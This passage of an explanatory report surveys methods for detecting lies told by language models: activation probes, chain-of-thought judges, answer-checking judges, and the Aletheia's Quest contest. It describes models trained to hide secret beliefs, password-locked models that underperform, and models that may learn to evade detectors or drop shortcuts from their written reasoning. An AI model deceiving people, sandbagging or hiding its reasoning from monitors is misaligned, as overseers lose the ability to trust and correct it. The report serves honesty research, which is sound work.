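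A second model can also check the answer itself. In 2026, a team from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built such a detector around Qwen 3.5 9B, which is much smaller than the models it had to judge. The judge first answers the question from its own knowledge, without seeing the suspect model's answer. It then rewrites the suspect's answer as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out hedges and filler. Finally, it classifies the answer as honest or deceptive, and one confident but false claim is enough for a verdict of deceptive. The program runs this last step twice, with the two options in opposite orders, in case the judge favours whichever comes first. Because this method is close to fact-checking, it can easily mistake an honest error for a lie.

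### Models told to lie

In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a comparison of all these methods except answer-checking. Cooney and colleagues asked models trivia questions and kept the ones each model answered correctly when it had no reason to lie. They then asked those questions again after giving the model one of 64 instructions to be honest or one of 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying instructions also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

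The tests covered 31 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. The models had between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All four detectors, including both probes, did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging, because more capable models might have been better liars. Cooney and colleagues think models probably represent whether they are being honest, and that detectors can read this more easily in capable models.

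Some of the chain-of-thought judge's improvement on stronger models seems to come simply from having reasoning to read. Its balanced accuracy was only 52 to 60% on four older models from Google and Meta that don't normally write out their reasoning, but at least 74% on all the others and up to 98% on the strongest. The researchers also didn't tell any model to hide its lie from a judge reading its reasoning, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a capable model tried.

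Small technical choices can change a detector's score a lot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test while flagging only 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The threshold for flagging an answer should have been based on each answer's average score, but the code pooled the scores of individual pieces of text from all the answers. Pooling gives long answers more weight, so a few short answers with high scores can exceed the threshold without raising it much. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

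That would still make a useful alarm in some settings. If 5% of answers were lies, about 80% of its flags would be right. But if only one answer in 1,000 were a lie, only 7% of its flags would be right.

### Models trained to hide something

When researchers tell a model to lie, its activations may reflect the instruction as much as the lie. Safety researchers worry more about a model that acquires a hidden goal during training and lies to protect it. Researchers don't have many such models to study, so they train model organisms with a known secret.

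Cooney and colleagues made 13 of these from two versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some believed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately got maths questions wrong if they were in English, invented academic citations about AI safety, or gave uncritical praise to anyone who seemed to work at Anthropic.

To make a model that hides a secret, the researchers wrote instructions describing the secret and how to deny it. They had a model answer about 2,000 questions while following these instructions, and another model lightly edited the answers. They then removed the instructions and trained the original model on the questions and edited answers, so that it behaved as if it still had the instructions.

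| Detector | Balanced accuracy when told to lie | Balanced accuracy when trained to hide a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Judge reading the chain of thought | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The first three rows give medians. The judge's figures for prompted lies are its scores on the two Qwen models before the extra training.

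The collapse of the ordinary probe is partly a matter of where the threshold was. Its AUROC fell less dramatically, from 0.91 to 0.75. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 could reach a balanced accuracy of

Φ(0.95/2) = 68%

with the best threshold. The probe scored 52% because a threshold that suited ordinary requests didn't suit questions about a secret. An auditor would face the same problem, since finding the best threshold requires examples of the very lies the auditor is looking for. The unrelated questions had less to recover. Their AUROC was 0.62, which allows about 59%.

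Training the secret into a model can also make it harder to detect. When the researchers instead instructed an unmodified Qwen model to hide the user's gender, the "did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 85%. The other probe and the unrelated questions were close to chance even then, so they seem to have failed on this sort of lie whether it came from instructions or training.

The judge's score of 0.82 overstates its ability to detect lies. To make sure that the models were lying, the researchers kept only answers whose chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief. The judge then looked for lies in that same chain of thought. The test would therefore have excluded any model that kept its secret out of its reasoning, which is the kind of liar the judge would miss. The training examples had also taught the models to think about their secrets explicitly.

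### A weak hope and a strong hope

How bad these results are depends on what people want from a detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several, even if it detects general misbehaviour rather than lying itself. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain hidden goal.

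A mediocre detector can satisfy the weak hope. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations contain a lie, and an auditor has time to read 100. An auditor who chose at random would find about 5 of the lies. One who read the 100 that a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 rated most suspicious would find about 17, if the probe's scores follow bell curves.

The strong hope requires a much more accurate detector. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The model denies having one, and a detector classifies the denial as honest. If the detector is right 65% of the time on both lies and truths, the auditor can be 65% confident that there is no hidden goal. Reaching 95% confidence would take a detector that is right 95% of the time. Asking again would help only if the detector's mistakes were independent, but a detector that missed a lie once would probably miss it again.

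Detectors that didn't read the chain of thought achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.91 at best on GLM 5.1, one of the strongest models tested, even on prompted lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for now but the weak hope is plausible.

### Proving what a model believes

These tests also depend on whether the model organisms were lying, rather than stating a new belief or repeating a trained reflex. Smith and colleagues stress the possibility of a reflex in their paper on evaluating deception detectors. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same possibility with a stick insect, which makes observers believe it is a twig without planning to deceive anybody.

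Researchers can look for evidence of a hidden belief in how a model behaves in other contexts, in its activations, or in how they trained it, but none of these is conclusive. A model may behave consistently only because it has learned a pattern, activations are hard to interpret, and training a model to repeat a claim doesn't guarantee that it believes the claim.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence of real beliefs in most of them. Many of the models' creators had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One common type performs badly unless the user supplies a password. It may have learned to imitate a weaker model when the password is missing, without believing that it is underperforming.

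Cooney and colleagues tested whether their own models acted on the secret belief in tasks unlike the training examples. In one task, a model that secretly assumed the user was a woman had to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb can depend on the speaker's gender. The model chose the feminine form, though it denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Across many such tasks, models with a gender secret acted on it 60% of the time in one version of Qwen and 78% in the other. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't score 100%, because many of the tasks could be answered without assuming a gender. An older model organism that was supposed to assume users were women treated them as men 23% of the time.

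The choice of model matters too, because a detector's success or failure is hard to interpret if the model can't describe itself reliably even when it has nothing to hide. Llama 3.3 70B, the model researchers have used most often for this work, is poor at describing itself. Before any special training, it said it had a hidden objective. It also falsely confessed to each of four secret behaviours on 17.5 to 20% of the questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

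Sometimes a model's answer is wrongly labelled as a lie or as honest because the test's answer key is wrong. One popular test counts a model as lying if it answers a question about dangerous science correctly in a neutral setting but incorrectly after the user hints at a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the test's questions, and it flagged about 30% as having a wrong, ambiguous or missing correct answer. Their own spot checks found a similar error rate. In one collection of Llama's answers, the checking model disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

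### Unfamiliar lies

*Liars' Bench*, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether detectors work on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models in seven settings, including insider trading and a game in which a model tries to convince somebody of a falsehood. In many of the settings, detectors that used probes or unrelated questions had a balanced accuracy near chance. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), a second model that read the transcripts did best overall. But it could not detect lies in which the tested model claimed not to know something.

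Probes can be unstable, as their results on those false claims of ignorance show. Al Zami and colleagues found that the benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it rated an honest answer as more suspicious than a lie about 88% of the time. A probe trained the same way but reading a later stage of the model's calculations had an AUROC of 0.94, yet it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

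*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Anthropic, November 2025) tested a range of lie detectors and ways of making models more honest. Cooney and colleagues report that probes like the one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues performed poorly in those tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This was discouraging because Claude was more capable than most of the models in earlier studies. However, results from one model can't establish whether capability was the reason, and the later comparison of 31 models found the opposite trend. Anthropic's labels seem to have been better than those in *Liars' Bench*. A check of Anthropic's version of the dangerous-science test found 15 potentially ambiguous labels and only one that seemed plainly wrong, and Cooney and colleagues disagreed with the checker about that one.

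In one study, training a detector on more lies helped mainly with the kinds of lie included in training. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, then trained Google's Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. This raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on those kinds of lie, but AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the model without extra training. Text classifiers trained on human lies have a similar weakness.

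The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each kind of lie. Training on one false claim of inability helped them recognise another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Some models may also not have been lying. In one setting, the researchers showed the model examples in which starred answers were correct, then put a star beside a wrong answer. The model chose the starred answer and justified it with scientific arguments that left out the star. The researchers labelled this a lie, but the model may have had no access to the real cause of its choice and produced a plausible reason instead.

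Larger models did much better even without special training. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked about lying. Models were also better at judging a transcript as if another AI had written it than at answering "did you lie?", perhaps because this took them out of a role they were playing. The near-perfect scores call for some caution because a GPT-5 judge helped decide which answers counted as lies, and the judge and the tested model could share the same mistaken idea of a lie. The judge changed about a quarter of the original labels, so lies were not easy to distinguish from confusion.

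### The Aletheia's Quest contest

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and NDIF's contest *Aletheia's Quest* tested lie detectors on lies that the detectors' designers had not seen. Nine independent teams prepared the lies, and the contest offered $50,000 in prizes. NDIF is an American service that lets researchers study the internals of large models remotely. Contestants could enter detectors that used only the conversation and further questions to the model, or detectors that also read the model's internals.

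EleutherAI led for most of the contest. Teams could see their scores on two practice datasets, Iris and Notus, each with answers from three families of models. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the organisers' basic detectors and for EleutherAI's final ones.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Basic probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.56 | 0.57 |
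| Basic judge reading the transcript | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| EleutherAI, without internals | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A basic judge had almost solved Iris, so Iris was too easy to show which good detectors were better. Notus was much harder, and EleutherAI's improvement on it is impressive. EleutherAI scored 0.926 overall without using model internals and 0.945 with them. On the last day, the team SAIN Groningen overtook it with scores of about 0.95 and 0.97.

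Access to internals therefore added surprisingly little. EleutherAI's white-box detector relied mostly on the answer-checking judge described above, combined with the suspect's own verdict on its transcript. It used a probe only when the transcript involved software tools and the judge found no factual claims to check. The team had trained more than ten probes during the contest, which often did well on the practice material but fell towards chance elsewhere. Each of the five it later tested on a wider collection of datasets did significantly worse than chance on at least one.

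EleutherAI worries that its judge succeeded by checking facts rather than detecting an intention to deceive. Many of the lies in the contest's development material were obvious falsehoods, such as a claim that Somalia is a delicious type of pasta. The contest's definition of a lie also doesn't require an intention to mislead. *Liars' Bench*, which uses the same definition, counts as a lie an answer in which a model announces that it will be deceptive and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg. Under this report's definition, that isn't a lie, because the model didn't present the statement as true.

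A judge can do better than chance even when the wording of the suspect's answer gives no clue. EleutherAI found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five, and 60 that it got wrong every time. The researchers paired every question with the same reply, in which Gemma apologised and said it didn't know. This reply was false for the 60 questions Gemma could answer. Three judges reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's, since whether a judge could answer a question predicted whether Gemma could, with an AUROC of about 0.82. This works because models learn from much of the same text, so it would not work for a secret that only the suspect knows.

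A model's activations might help in such cases. Al Zami and colleagues studied 190 replies in which Llama said it didn't know, always in exactly the same sentence; 78 of these replies were lies. They measured how Llama's activations differed between questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, with the same denial after every question, and used that difference to score the 190 replies. The AUROC was 0.79, while 97.5% of random scoring rules got no more than 0.73. The method also worked on a model from Mistral, worked only slightly on one from Qwen, and failed on Gemma. It may detect what the model knows, but it could also be detecting differences between the questions, since the lies and the honest replies were answers to different questions.

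The organisers ranked entries on ten datasets that contestants had not seen, and scores were lower than in practice. After the contest, Al Zami and colleagues tested their own detector on eight of these datasets. They calculate that the leading white-box entry averaged an AUROC of 0.868 on the same eight, which corresponds to roughly 79% accuracy on equal numbers of lies and truths. The winner of the white-box track asked the suspect model to judge its own transcript. A simple probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained on statements with honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.784, which would have put it fifth among 30 entries, so it is too early to dismiss probes.

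The best white-box AUROC on individual datasets ranged from 0.99 for a model hiding the user's gender to 0.61 for Blood on the Clocktower, a game like Werewolf in which players have secret roles. An AUROC of 0.61 equals about 58% accuracy, not much better than people do with human lies. The game result fits EleutherAI's worry, because general knowledge doesn't reveal which player is the demon. The 0.99 may overstate how well the detector recognises lies. In the tests that Cooney and colleagues designed for such models, the lies are about gender and the honest answers are about other things, such as age or hair colour. If the contest used a similar design, a detector could have scored well by picking up the topic instead of the lie.

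### Training a model against its detector

Using a lie detector to train a model not to lie may make the detector less reliable. If the model loses reward whenever a probe flags its answer, it can learn either to be honest or to lie in ways the probe misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines this risk. Some probes had AUROCs above 0.99 on lies like those in their training data, but they may not perform as well on a model that has been trained against them.

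The same could happen with written reasoning. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions taking a shortcut. The model could stop taking shortcuts, or it could keep taking them without mentioning them. If it did some of each, anyone judging it by its reasoning would overestimate how much its behaviour had improved.

This matters most for the chain-of-thought judge, the only detector that did well on the models trained to hide a belief. A developer can protect it by using it to monitor a model but not to train it. But a developer who kept retraining a model until the judge flagged nothing would still be selecting for both honest models and dishonest ones that the judge can't catch.

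Cooney and colleagues did not test any of the detectors they compared against a model trained to beat them. They suggest a contest in which one team builds models that lie and evade detection, and another team tries to catch them. The first team could still use only lies that it had some way to expose. A capable model might also notice that it was being tested and lie more clumsily than it would in ordinary use.

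### Who can use these detectors

The detectors need different kinds of access, and most people who talk to a chatbot have very little.

| Method | What it needs | Who can usually use it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | The probabilities of the model's replies, and labelled lies | The developer, and some outside programmers |
| Activation probe | The model's internals, and labelled lies | The developer, and auditors it lets in |
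| Judge reading the chain of thought | The full written reasoning | The developer, and users if the service shows it |
| Judge checking the answer | The question, the answer and a second model | Anyone |

Anyone with enough computing power can use all four on open-weight models. EleutherAI argues that independent research on AI lying depends on such models, because outsiders can't properly examine closed ones. Researchers can use remote services like NDIF to study a model's activations without having their own copy. Auditors could get similar access to a closed model, but only if the company agreed to provide it.

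Auditors also need continued access to a model. Cooney and colleagues trained separate probes for every model, including each version with a new secret. An auditor with a probe for last month's chatbot would therefore need to regain access after an update, collect new examples and set the threshold again.

Ordinary users can at least ask another company's chatbot to check an answer. This is likely to help more than watching for hedges or evasive questions, the signs that gave away the deceiver in the festival game. The judge in EleutherAI's detector is small enough to run on a good home computer, and stronger judges should perform better. One team had the top score in the first week of the contest but lost its place because its judge was stronger than the rules allowed.

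A second chatbot can check a claim that Canberra is in New Zealand, but not a heating company chatbot's claim that only one engineer is free this week. The company could check that claim in its diary. It could also read the instructions it gave its chatbot, which might make a lie detector unnecessary. The customer can't see the diary or the instructions, and would also have to trust the company if it said its own tests had found no sign of lying.
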